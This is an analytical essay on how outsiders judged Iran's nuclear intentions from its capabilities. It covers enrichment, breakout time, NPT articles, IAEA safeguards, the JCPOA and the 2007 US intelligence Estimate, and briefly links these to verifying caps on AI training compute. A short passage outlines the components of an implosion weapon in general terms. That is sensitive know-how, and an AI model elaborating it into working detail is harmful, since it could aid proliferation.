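# Judging intent from latent capability: Iran's nuclear program and its lessons for AI agreements

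## Iran's nuclear program and the question of intent

Iran's nuclear program began under the shah, with American help. By 2025 it included a power reactor at Bushehr, a research reactor in Tehran, a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan and three working enrichment plants. Iran says the program is meant to supply reactors with fuel. The United States, Israel and several European governments have long suspected that it is also meant to give Iran a nuclear weapon, or at least the means to build one quickly. Until 2021 inspectors could count most of the equipment, and the dispute was mainly about its purpose. The equipment is weak evidence of that purpose, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make the explosive material for a bomb.

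Suspicion that Iran would seek nuclear weapons predates the Islamic Republic. In 1974 US intelligence analysts considered what the shah would do if other countries went ahead with nuclear weapons, and wrote that "we have no doubt Iran will follow suit", as Treverton recounts in *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013). Governments that agreed to cap the computation used to train AI models would also find it hard to judge intent, since the same data centers could be used for both permitted and forbidden training runs.

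### From uranium to a weapon

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. A conversion plant first turns uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. A centrifuge then spins the gas at high speed, so the heavier molecules drift toward the wall and the gas nearer the center becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge achieves so little, operators link many into a cascade, where each stage passes its product to the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, reports in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) that a cascade at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, originally held 164 centrifuges.

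According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, fuel for research reactors can contain 20 percent, and weapons typically need about 90 percent. These percentages make the step from 20 or 60 percent to 90 percent look larger than it is. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment only 19 remain, and at 20 percent only 4. At 60 percent there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235, and at 90 percent one for every nine. These ratios are only a rough guide to the work of enrichment, but they explain why stocks at 20 and 60 percent cause particular concern, since relatively little extra effort would bring them to weapon grade.

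The last stretch of enrichment also uses the same kind of machine. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes what inspectors found on 28 May 2025 at Fordow, an enrichment plant near Qom. In one unit, up to 870 IR-6 centrifuges were enriching natural uranium to 5 percent. In another, up to 350 IR-6 centrifuges were enriching 20 percent material to 60 percent. Iran had begun feeding this second group with 20 percent material instead of 5 percent in December 2024. That change alone raised the plant's output of 60 percent uranium sharply, to more than 34 kilograms a month.

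Such equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and forbidden uses. An operator can change a plant's declared purpose as easily as the material fed into it. Iran told the IAEA in October 2009 that Fordow would enrich uranium to 5 percent, and by June 2011 it had revised this to 20 percent, the IAEA reported.

Plutonium is another route to a bomb. A reactor produces it in its fuel, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the used fuel. Iran's unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak caused concern as a possible source of plutonium, but there is no known evidence that Iran has had a reprocessing plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Most of the dispute has therefore concerned uranium.

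A state with enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb must still weaponize it, which means designing the device, making its explosives, detonators and neutron source, and fitting it to a missile. US officials and the IAEA hold that Iran once pursued an implosion device for its Shahab-3 missile. To make such a device, engineers convert the enriched gas to metal, then cast and machine the metal into a core. They surround the core with high explosive, which must squeeze it quickly and evenly until a chain reaction can sustain itself. The detonators must fire almost simultaneously, and the neutron source must start the reaction at the right moment. Much of this work can be done without uranium, through computer models and explosives tests, and some of it resembles work on ordinary munitions, so it is much easier to disguise than an enrichment plant with thousands of centrifuges.

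### Latent capability, hedging and breakout

Latent capability means the materials, equipment and knowledge that would let a state build something forbidden if it decided to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's conduct between 2023 and 2025, describes a range from a country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor to countries with large-scale enrichment, expertise in the relevant explosives and suitable missiles. Many countries in this range show no sign of wanting a bomb.

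Hedging means deliberately keeping or improving latent capability without deciding to use it. The scholars Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran call it "latency with intent". A government may hedge to gain some of the security of a bomb without the penalties for building one, or because its leaders cannot agree on whether to build. Another scholar, Vipin Narang, describes "hard hedgers", states that stop just short of a working weapons program. His criteria are the ability to make weapon-grade material, theoretical work on weapons, work on delivery vehicles, and mainstream debate about whether to seek the bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds all of them in Iran from 2023 to 2025 and therefore treats Iran as a hedger.

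The classification is reasonable, but it rests on inference, because outsiders who count centrifuges and watch missile tests cannot observe a leader's reasons for paying for them. A country with an ambitious fuel industry and no interest in weapons would own much of the same hardware. On Narang's account, even a hard hedger needs a political decision before it builds a weapon.

Breakout is the move from permitted capability to the forbidden result. For Iran, it means producing enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, and breakout time is how long that would take after a decision to do it. Breakout time depends on a state's enrichment capacity, the size of its enriched uranium stockpile, and how far that stockpile has already been enriched. It can therefore shrink for years without anyone deciding to build a weapon. It also does not include weaponization, which may take longer than the enrichment.

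Covert breakout is breakout at secret sites instead of declared ones. Published breakout times usually assume that Iran would use its declared plants, since nobody can calculate the output of a plant they don't know exists. Breakout time therefore supports only modest claims, such as a US State Department official's statement to the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals.

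### What the treaty forbids, requires and allows

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Iran ratified in 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties, including Iran, accept the obligations of non-nuclear-weapon states. Three articles in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), matter most for Iran.

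Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices from anyone, "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them.

Article III requires the state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The safeguards' only purpose is to verify that the state is keeping its promises, to prevent it from diverting nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. The article also directs that safeguards avoid hampering the state's economic or technological development.

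Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties must exercise this right in conformity with Articles I and II, the first of which bars the nuclear-weapon states from spreading weapons.

None of these articles mentions enrichment, sets a maximum level of uranium-235 or limits how much material a state may hold. The treaty also doesn't define "manufacture", so it is unclear how far a state may go toward a weapon before it has begun to make one. Purpose still matters legally because of the word "peaceful" in Article IV. Two identical plants could have different legal standing if one served a power industry and the other a weapons project. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests,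 so a state could in principle build up capability while in the treaty and then leave.

### Safeguards and their limits

Safeguards are the declarations, accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their basis is the comprehensive safeguards agreement that Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, which for Iran took effect on 15 May 1974. Under such an agreement, a state declares its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the facilities connected with them, and inspectors check whether the declaration is correct and complete. They weigh and sample material, seal cylinders, install cameras and collect environmental samples that can reveal particles of uranium.

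For decades, IAEA safeguards were in practice a system of bookkeeping at sites governments chose to declare. The model safeguards agreement, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, allows the IAEA to require "only the minimum amount of information and data" it needs to carry out its duties. Iraq exploited this arrangement, belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting inspections while it pursued a weapons program at undeclared sites. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, the exposure of secret programs in Iraq and North Korea led the IAEA to begin strengthening the system in 1993.

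The main result was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from May 1997. A state that adopts one must describe its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as related research and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Inspectors gain access at short notice and can take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. The treaty does not require states to accept a protocol. Iran signed one on 18 December 2003 but has never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily until early 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021.

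Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to supply design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as its government decides to build it or authorizes construction, which gives inspectors time to plan and other governments time to react. The older rule, from 1976, required this information no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered the facility, so a government could build for years without telling anyone.

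Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, after exiles had revealed the unfinished plant at Natanz. It announced in March 2007 that it would return to the older rule, applied the modified code again from January 2016, and stopped once more in February 2021. Its safeguards agreement permits changes to such arrangements only by mutual consent, so both withdrawals look improper, though the legal position is less clear than either side suggests. The Congressional Research Service reports that in March 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser described Iran's refusal to supply design information as "inconsistent with" its obligations, but found it difficult to conclude that the refusal by itself breached the safeguards agreement. Six months later Iran disclosed Fordow, which was already under construction.

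Safeguards focus on nuclear material, which limits what inspectors can learn about intent. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". Inspectors can ask to visit a site where no uranium is present, but member states disagree about how far that right extends. Inspectors therefore have the clearest legal authority at enrichment plants, where the evidence of intent is ambiguous, and weaker authority in the workshops where a weapon would be built.

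### The bodies that judge

The IAEA's secretariat is its professional staff, led since 2019 by Director General Rafael Grossi. It sends inspectors, analyzes what they bring back and reports what it could and could not verify. It refers to the questions about Iranian work relevant to a nuclear explosive as "possible military dimensions".

The Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member states, assesses the secretariat's findings. Under the IAEA's statute, it can find a state in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement, call for a remedy and report the case to the UN Security Council. The board has found Iran in noncompliance twice. In September 2005 it based its finding on a record of concealment that included undeclared uranium imports, undeclared enrichment tests and the separation of some plutonium. In June 2025 it cited Iran's failure to cooperate fully with an investigation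 into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and later that year the council issued a binding order to suspend enrichment. This made enrichment unlawful for Iran, although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention it. These decisions concern Iran's dealings with inspectors and the council's own demands. No body has ruled on whether Iran broke Article II of the treaty, which bans it from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and the treaty has no procedure for deciding this.

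The US intelligence community, which includes the CIA, addresses intent more directly. Its most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate. A senior policymaker, Congress or the National Intelligence Council may ask for one. Officers of the council set the terms of reference, and an analyst, often on loan from the CIA, writes a draft. Representatives of the participating agencies then review the draft line by line before the agency heads consider it for approval. According to Treverton, this review took several rounds of several days each for the 2007 Estimate on Iran. That Estimate judged that Tehran had halted its weapons program in 2003 but was at least keeping the option open.

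Each main judgment in an Estimate carries a confidence level of high, moderate or low. This level describes how well the evidence supports the judgment, not how likely the event is, so analysts can think something probable and still have low confidence in their reasons. After a 2002 Estimate wrongly said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the council took more care over such language and had the agencies that collect intelligence formally review their own sources. Readers outside government still see the conclusions but seldom the sources behind them.

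### The 2015 deal and the main events since 2002

In July 2015 Iran concluded a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with six powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. The deal limited what Iran could do in return for relief from sanctions, so the negotiators did not need to agree on what Iran wanted. Iran could enrich uranium only at the commercial-scale plant at Natanz, using no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other forms. It had to disable the original core of the Arak reactor and could not produce uranium or plutonium metal for 15 years.

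The agreement's monitoring went well beyond ordinary safeguards. Iran agreed to apply both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors could enter Natanz and Fordow daily on request, track uranium ore concentrate and monitor the production of centrifuge rotors. One section dealt with activities that could contribute to the design of a nuclear explosive, which ordinary safeguards barely cover.

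Together, the limits on machines and material were meant to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least one year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb at its declared plants. Some of the limits would have begun to expire in January 2026.

The deal also contained a "snapback" clause. If a participant alleged a serious breach, the Security Council would have to vote on whether to continue the relief from UN sanctions. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the continuation. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in August 2025, though China, Russia and Iran deny that the three had the right to.

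By then little of the deal survived. President Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States in May 2018, when Iran was still within the limits, according to official reports. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019 and stopped carrying out its commitments altogether in February 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian exile group reveals the undeclared enrichment site at Natanz. |
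| October 2003 | Iran agrees with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment. |
| February 2006 | The IAEA board reports Iran to the Security Council after Iran resumes centrifuge research. |
| September 2009 | Iran tells the IAEA that it is building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow. |
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and six powers conclude the JCPOA, which takes effect on 16 January 2016. |
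| 8 May 2018 | The United States withdraws from the JCPOA. |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching uranium to 60 percent. |
| June 2025 | Israel, from 13 June, and then the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites. |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel go to war with Iran; a ceasefire follows on 8 April. |
| December 2026 | Iran and the United States have no final agreement, and the bombed sites remain closed to inspectors. |

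A US-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 set aside 60 days for talks on the nuclear program and sanctions, but the period ended on 17 August without a deal. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that the United States did not need one. Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that diplomacy was still possible if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while it is under threat of attack. The IAEA stopped almost all its safeguards work in Iran when the war began in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), but since the strikes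 of June 2025 the agency has been unable to verify what happened to the uranium enriched to 60 percent.

The argument over Iran's intentions comes down to four questions:

1. Did Iran's work on a weapon stop in 2003, or did parts of it continue in another form?
2. What is the enrichment for, when Iran's one working power reactor runs on uranium from Russia?
3. Is hedging lawful under a treaty that forbids manufacturing a weapon and protects peaceful nuclear work?
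4. If Iran's leaders decided to build a bomb, would anyone see it in time to respond?

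## The view that Iran halted weapon work and kept the option open

In December 2007 the US intelligence agencies announced that Iran had run a secret nuclear weapons program, had stopped it in the fall of 2003, and was keeping open the option of restarting it. Two years earlier the same agencies had judged that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons, so how convincing this view is depends a good deal on why they changed their minds.

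### The making of the 2007 Estimate

The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to write a new Estimate on Iran. Iran was making progress with enrichment, and some of the information behind the council's last assessment was several years old. Members of Congress worried that President George W. Bush's administration was preparing for war with Iran, and Treverton recounts that they wrote a demand for a comprehensive Estimate into the defense authorization act for 2007.

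The 2002 Estimate on Iraq shaped how analysts prepared the 2007 Estimate on Iran. A presidential commission had found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, and a Senate committee had criticized the CIA's leaders for not encouraging analysts to question assumptions or consider other explanations. *Understanding the NIE* (Squassoni 2007) describes the criticism that the 2002 analysts had assumed Iraq's intentions and then interpreted its capabilities to match. The 2007 analysts stated at the outset that they did not assume Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons. A new rule also required the agencies that collected intelligence to review their own sources, in response to a disagreement in 2002 over how much weight various sources deserved.

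Despite these changes, the main judgments still matched those of 2005 when Thomas Fingar, the council's chairman, received a nearly final draft in early June 2007. They included the assessment "that Iran seeks nuclear weapons". The draft needed only the approval of the agency heads. But the agencies had begun collecting significant new intelligence in the first half of the year, so Fingar delayed the Estimate to let analysts evaluate it.

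*US Finds That Iran Halted Nuclear Arms Bid in 2003* (Linzer and Warrick, 2007) described a long internal debate that summer over whether intercepted Iranian conversations were reliable. According to Time, American eavesdroppers had heard hard-liners complaining to one another about the decision to stop work on a weapon. Fingar later said in a Council on Foreign Relations interview with Greg Bruno that the new material came from more than one source and covered a wide range of nuclear activities and intentions.

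Iranian officials who suspected that Americans were listening could have staged their complaints, so three separate teams looked for signs that Iran had planted the information. By Fingar's account, all three concluded that it had not. Analysts also reassessed the old and new evidence in light of each other. They wrote an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the new information might mean for Iran's intentions and capabilities, and Fingar asked a separate staff responsible for analytic standards to review the draft. The finished Estimate ran to 140 pages, with about 1,500 source notes.

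The heads of the agencies met on 27 November to approve the draft Estimate and first decided not to publish any part of it. They thought it largely confirmed earlier Estimates, with the main exception being the judgment that Iran had halted its weapon work. New standards required analysts to draw attention to changed judgments, so the agency heads put the halt in the opening sentence, followed by the judgment that Iran was keeping the weapons option open. Six days later the Bush administration published the key judgments.

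### The key judgments and their confidence levels

In the published summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the agencies first judge with high confidence that Tehran "halted its nuclear weapons program" in fall 2003. High confidence generally means that they have high-quality information or that the question allows a solid judgment, but they warned that such judgments can still be wrong. The summary also compares the new judgments with those of May 2005.

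| Question | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Iran want nuclear weapons? | Yes. It is determined to develop them despite its obligations and outside pressure, though it is not immovable (high confidence). | Its present intention is unknown. At a minimum it is keeping the option open (moderate to high). |
| Is weapon work under way? | The comparison gives no separate judgment. | Military entities worked on weapons until fall 2003 (high). The halt lasted at least several years (high). Iran had not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate). |
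| Why did Iran stop? | The 2005 analysts had detected no halt. | Mainly because of scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work (high). |
| When could Iran have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon? | By the end of the decade, if its progress sped up. | Late 2009 at the earliest, which is very unlikely, and probably between 2010 and 2015 (moderate). |

The agencies were most confident about events four years old and less confident that weapon work had not restarted by mid-2007. Their estimates of when Iran could have enough uranium for a weapon had hardly changed since 2005. The main change was that they no longer made a firm claim about Iran's intentions and instead said they did not know whether it currently intended to develop weapons. Squassoni observed that many readers went further than the agencies and took the halt to mean that Iran no longer wanted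 weapons.

A footnote to the opening sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization, and covert work on uranium conversion and enrichment. The definition excluded Iran's declared conversion and enrichment work, so the agencies could report a halt while Iran was running some 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, complained in *Misreading the Iran Report* (2007) that the halt applied only to building warheads, which he considered less important than producing bomb material. He was right that a hurried reader would miss the exclusion, but his summary was too narrow because the definition also included secret enrichment, which the agencies judged Iran had probably halted too. They also thought, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use secret sites if it made uranium for a weapon, so a halt to secret enrichment would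 have mattered a great deal.

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, and the National Intelligence Council, which was responsible for the Estimate, were less sure that everything had stopped. They accepted that Iran had halted the activities in question, but because of gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that this amounted to a halt of the entire weapons program. This is a serious reservation that leaves room for a smaller effort no American agency had noticed, and the Estimate's opening sentence does not mention the reservation.

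### From exposure to a reversible decision

The agencies also drew a larger conclusion about how Iran's leaders make decisions:

1. The exposure of Iran's undeclared nuclear work brought international scrutiny and pressure.
2. Iran's leaders responded by halting the weapons program.
3. Their response indicated that they weighed costs against benefits and were not rushing to a bomb at any price.
4. Other governments might therefore persuade them to extend the halt, but the leaders could also reverse it.

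The dates fit the first two steps. In June 2003, ten months after exiles revealed Natanz, the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it processed and stored the material. On 12 September the IAEA's board demanded full cooperation by the end of October, and in October Iran agreed to suspend enrichment. The intelligence agencies date the halt to that same fall.

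Support for the halt comes from French, Israeli and IAEA sources as well as American intercepts. In *Rouhani and the Iranian Bomb*, François Nicoullaud (2013), a former French ambassador to Tehran, credits Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, with a leading role in stopping a secret weapons program run by the Revolutionary Guards. According to Inter Press Service, Nicoullaud described conversations indicating that Rouhani had difficulty getting individual researchers to obey the order. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, also accepted that Iran had apparently stopped for a time in 2003, but he believed it had since resumed (Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, 2007). The IAEA later dated the end of the organized project to late 2003.

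Some British analysts suspected Iranian deception. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008), a compendium of criticism for the Heritage Foundation, quotes an unnamed British official who thought that Iranians who knew about the wiretaps would "say anything to throw us off". Other skeptics pointed to Ali Reza Asgari, a defector from the Revolutionary Guards who might have been a double agent. Deception is possible, but this would have been an odd story to plant, because anyone who believed that Iran had stopped weapon work in 2003 would also believe that it had been doing that work, which Tehran denies.

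The evidence about why Iran stopped is weaker. Kissinger found it more plausible that the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq had frightened Iran's leaders into stopping. He dated the halt to February 2003, just before the Iraq war, while the agencies dated it to that fall. The mistake does not refute his argument, since American troops were still on two of Iran's borders in the fall.

Phillips also thought the threat of American force was the main pressure on Iran in 2003. He compared Iran with Libya, whose leader, Muammar Qadhafi, reportedly told Italy's prime minister that he had given up his weapons programs because he feared an American attack. John Bolton, who was undersecretary of state for arms control in 2003, wrote in an op-ed that the United States was then "nowhere near exerting any significant diplomatic pressure on Iran" (reproduced on the blog Pundita, 2007).

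Gary Sick, an Iran scholar who had served on the National Security Council, offered Time a different explanation based on the same war. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had fought Iran for eight years and had tried to build its own bomb. In his view, Iran lost its main reason for wanting a bomb when the Americans removed Saddam. INSS (2026), a publication of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also traces the revival of Iran's nuclear efforts to the Iran-Iraq War. If Sick was right, Iran stopped largely because it no longer needed a bomb, and the halt is weak evidence of how it responds to pressure.

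If fear of invasion alone explained the halt, weapon work should have stopped around the fall of Baghdad in April 2003 and resumed once the United States was bogged down in Iraq. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *The U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran and Its Aftermath* (2008), a roundtable of Israeli experts, describes roughly that pattern in uranium conversion and enrichment, which Iran restarted after concluding in 2005 that it faced no real threat of attack.

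Weapon work fits the pattern less well. The agencies placed its halt months after the invasion of Iraq, near the IAEA's deadline, and had moderate confidence that it had not resumed by mid-2007. Kissinger's explanation was that once the secret effort had leaked, Iran's leaders might have thought another one too dangerous. They could instead advance enrichment as a civilian program and add the warhead later. But this explanation, like the agencies' own, attributes much of the continued halt to exposure.

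The causes most likely worked together. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* attributes the halt to both international pressure and the risk of attack, and inspectors' demands must have seemed more threatening with American troops across the border. The phrase "international scrutiny and pressure" could include fear of attack, but the published judgments do not mention the invasion of Iraq. Without the classified evidence, it is hard to see what justified high confidence that exposure was the primary cause.

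The agencies then generalized from this one decision to how Iran's leaders think. Kissinger objected that leaders who weigh costs and benefits may still choose to pursue a bomb, depending on what they count as a cost. Treverton distinguishes puzzles, which better information can solve, from mysteries, which depend on how people will choose. The new intelligence solved the puzzle of whether weapon work had stopped. The analysts used that answer to infer how Iran would respond to threats and inducements, which was a mystery.

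Iran's later conduct only partially supports this inference. In early 2006 it resumed enrichment and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and it kept enriching after the Security Council imposed sanctions that December. Pressure had evidently worked better on weapon work than on enrichment. Leaders who weigh consequences could still have acted this way. Secret weapon design would be hard to defend if discovered and of little use without enriched uranium, whereas Iran could publicly defend enrichment as a treaty right.

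Iran's leaders may also not have known the full extent of the weapons work they halted in 2003. The agencies had high confidence that military entities had worked on weapons under government direction. But Nicoullaud told Inter Press Service he guessed that most people, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, "were surprised by the extent of the activities". His guess is not enough to overturn the agencies' judgment, but if he was right, the 2003 order was partly an attempt by Iran's leaders to regain control of their own researchers. It would then be weaker evidence of how they would treat a weapons program they had deliberately chosen.

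The final step, that Iran could reverse the halt, is the easiest to accept, because an order to stop work does not erase what engineers have learned. The agencies wrote that only a political decision to abandon the goal of nuclear weapons would plausibly keep Iran from eventually producing them, and that even this decision would be "inherently reversible". They could not tell whether Iran's leaders had already set a deadline or conditions for restarting. Treverton records the objection that if the agencies had taken four years to discover that the program had stopped, they might take just as long to discover that it had resumed.

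### What theories of hedging predict

Scholars had described this kind of conduct before the agencies attributed it to Iran. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people feared in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of his answer was hedging, which he defined as a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. Hedging requires "an indigenous technical capacity to produce [nuclear weapons] within a relatively short time frame" (Levite, quoted in Bowen and Moran, 2015). An observer should see a hedging state preserve or improve its own means of making a bomb without finishing one or dismantling those means. The agencies' 2007 description of Iran fits this pattern well, since it had halted its weapon work while its enrichment grew.

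Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* offers a theory of which states hedge and how. Technical hedgers such as Argentina and Brazil have some of the necessary technology but have not turned it into weapons. Insurance hedgers such as Japan and Germany rely on the United States but keep the option of building weapons in case it abandons them.

According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book *Seeking the Bomb*, domestic politics determines the nuclear strategy of states without a formal guarantee from a great power. If there is no political consensus for acquiring weapons, the state becomes a hard hedger, whose position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". A state that has such a consensus actively pursues a bomb, and may sprint for one, hide the work, or shelter behind a powerful patron. *Seeking the bomb or a bomb option*, from the PIR Center, a Russian research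 group, applies this scheme to Iran and also classes it as a hard hedger.

Narang expects a hard hedger to do some theoretical work on weapons, so evidence of modest weapon research after 2003 would count against the agencies' claim that Iran "halted" its weapon work, but it would not disprove that Iran was hedging. A firm consensus among Iran's leaders to build a bomb, or a secret enrichment plant combined with active weapon engineering, would be much stronger evidence against hedging. Iran before 2003, as the agencies described it, looks more like a state hiding a weapons program than a hedger.

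However, outsiders can seldom observe that consensus. Until a state takes the final steps, hedging and slow pursuit can look the same. Kissinger suggested that Iran would add a warhead once it had the uranium. Until then, Iran's expected behavior would be nearly the same under his view as under Narang's theory. Levite (2019) urged researchers to consider alternative explanations for the nuclear activity they observe, and stressed that they depend on good primary data.

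The regional war that began in October 2023 tested the theory under much greater pressure. Iran could by then produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, and its officials threatened for the first time to build weapons if enemies crossed certain lines. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that Iran's leaders changed course during 2024, as the country's other defenses weakened and they came to fear that the threats would invite an attack. They tried to lower tensions and did not rush to build a bomb, although the study concludes that weaponization work quietly advanced. Both a hedger weighing the risks and a government waiting for a safer moment would behave this way.

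Theorists disagree about whether hedging protects a state. Matthew Fuhrmann argues that latent capability can deter attack when the state can produce bomb material, the stakes for it are high, and its program is not clearly meant for weapons. Iran arguably met all three conditions, but Israel and the United States still bombed it in June 2025. Tristan Volpe's theory fits the outcome better. He argues that a state very close to a bomb can easily make its threats believable, but struggles to convince others that it will hold back if they comply.

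The attack also changed the calculation that had supposedly kept Iran from building a bomb. Ali Shamkhani was defense minister under President Mohammad Khatami, who was in office when Iran halted weapon work. INSS reports that Shamkhani later said that, back in that post, he would have supported developing a nuclear bomb, and that the June 2025 war showed Iran should have acquired one. His remarks illustrate how a halt motivated by the expected harm of building a bomb can lose support when holding back becomes harmful too, but they do not establish that Iran's leaders decided to build one.

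### Publication and the argument over the opening sentence

The agency heads had not written the 2007 judgments for the public. In October 2007 the director of national intelligence, Michael McConnell, had made it policy not to declassify key judgments. *Intelligence Estimates* (Best, 2007) quotes him explaining that he did not want young analysts writing with a public or political debate in mind.

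Bush overrode the policy on the weekend after the Estimate was finished. The United States had used its intelligence for years to win other governments' support against Iran, so it had some duty to tell them its assessment had changed. Officials also expected a leak. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, pointed out that the 2005 conclusion was already public and that Congress would accuse the administration of hiding the new one.

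Hadley felt unable to rewrite the text for the same reason. Members of Congress could compare a public version with the classified one, and any difference would revive the charge of manipulation. In 2002, the White House had published a separate paper based on the Iraq Estimate, and that paper had become notorious. So a sentence meant for officials who knew the subject well reached the public almost unchanged.

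Fingar told Bruno in their interview that his office had never expected the judgments to be published and would have framed them differently if it had. That defense is not wholly convincing, because Congress had asked for an unclassified summary when it ordered the Estimate, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the Estimate a "great victory". In *Time to Talk to Iran*, Kagan (2007) wrote that Bush could no longer attack Iran, or credibly threaten to, unless Iran did something extremely provocative. In *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, Goodman and Bowen (2008) also thought the finding had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future.

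Bush said that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. He quoted the journalist David Sanger on the irony that the Estimate had relieved the pressure that, by its own account, had stopped the weapons program. But INSS's *The Impact of the NIE* (2008) found the positions of Germany and the Security Council's five permanent members basically unchanged a few weeks later, and the council adopted a third sanctions resolution in March 2008. The Estimate probably made sanctions diplomacy harder but did not stop it. It seems to have done more damage to the threat of military action.

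Many critics attacked the agencies' motives. The Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010) reports that former CIA director James Woolsey called the Estimate "deceptive" and Representative Peter Hoekstra called it "a piece of trash". Other objections had more substance. Kissinger argued that the agencies strayed into policy by suggesting that scrutiny and incentives might extend the halt. Phillips complained that the published judgments ignored Iran's missiles. David Kay, who had led the search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, told Bernard Gwertzman in a Council on Foreign Relations interview that the published version was seriously flawed.

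Bolton made the sharpest objection to the opening sentence. He argued that the agencies had either wanted to restrain Bush's policy, which was not their job, or failed to foresee the effect of their own words. He asked why the sentence came first if it was not their most important point. Hadley had a related concern, that the question of enrichment mattered more than the one the agencies had answered.

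Michael Hayden, the CIA director, defended the evidence. He told complaining officials that he had spent several afternoons pressing Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the officer who led work on the Estimate, to prove their case, and that they had done so. His support matters because he had access to the classified sources, but it does not answer Bolton's question about emphasis.

Fingar defended the judgments but conceded that they could have been presented better. He told Bruno that the full Estimate dealt at length with enrichment and missiles, and that a public version should have reminded readers that Iran was still developing both. In *Reducing Uncertainty*, a lecture at Stanford, Fingar (2009) described the intended message as a warning that time was limited but diplomacy might work. He said the agencies had previously seen no chance of deterring Iran. That overstates the change, because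 in 2005 they had stopped short of calling Iran immovable.

Treverton judged Bolton's criticism "overheated but not wrong". The sentence came first because the council's rules called for analysts to highlight a changed judgment, but he thought the council should have anticipated how readers would take it. In his view, it should have addressed the whole nuclear program, or at least begun with a prominent warning that it was not addressing Iran's declared nuclear work. He also advised the council to write future judgments assuming the public would see them. He still thought the finding itself had held up over time.

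### The judgment through 2012

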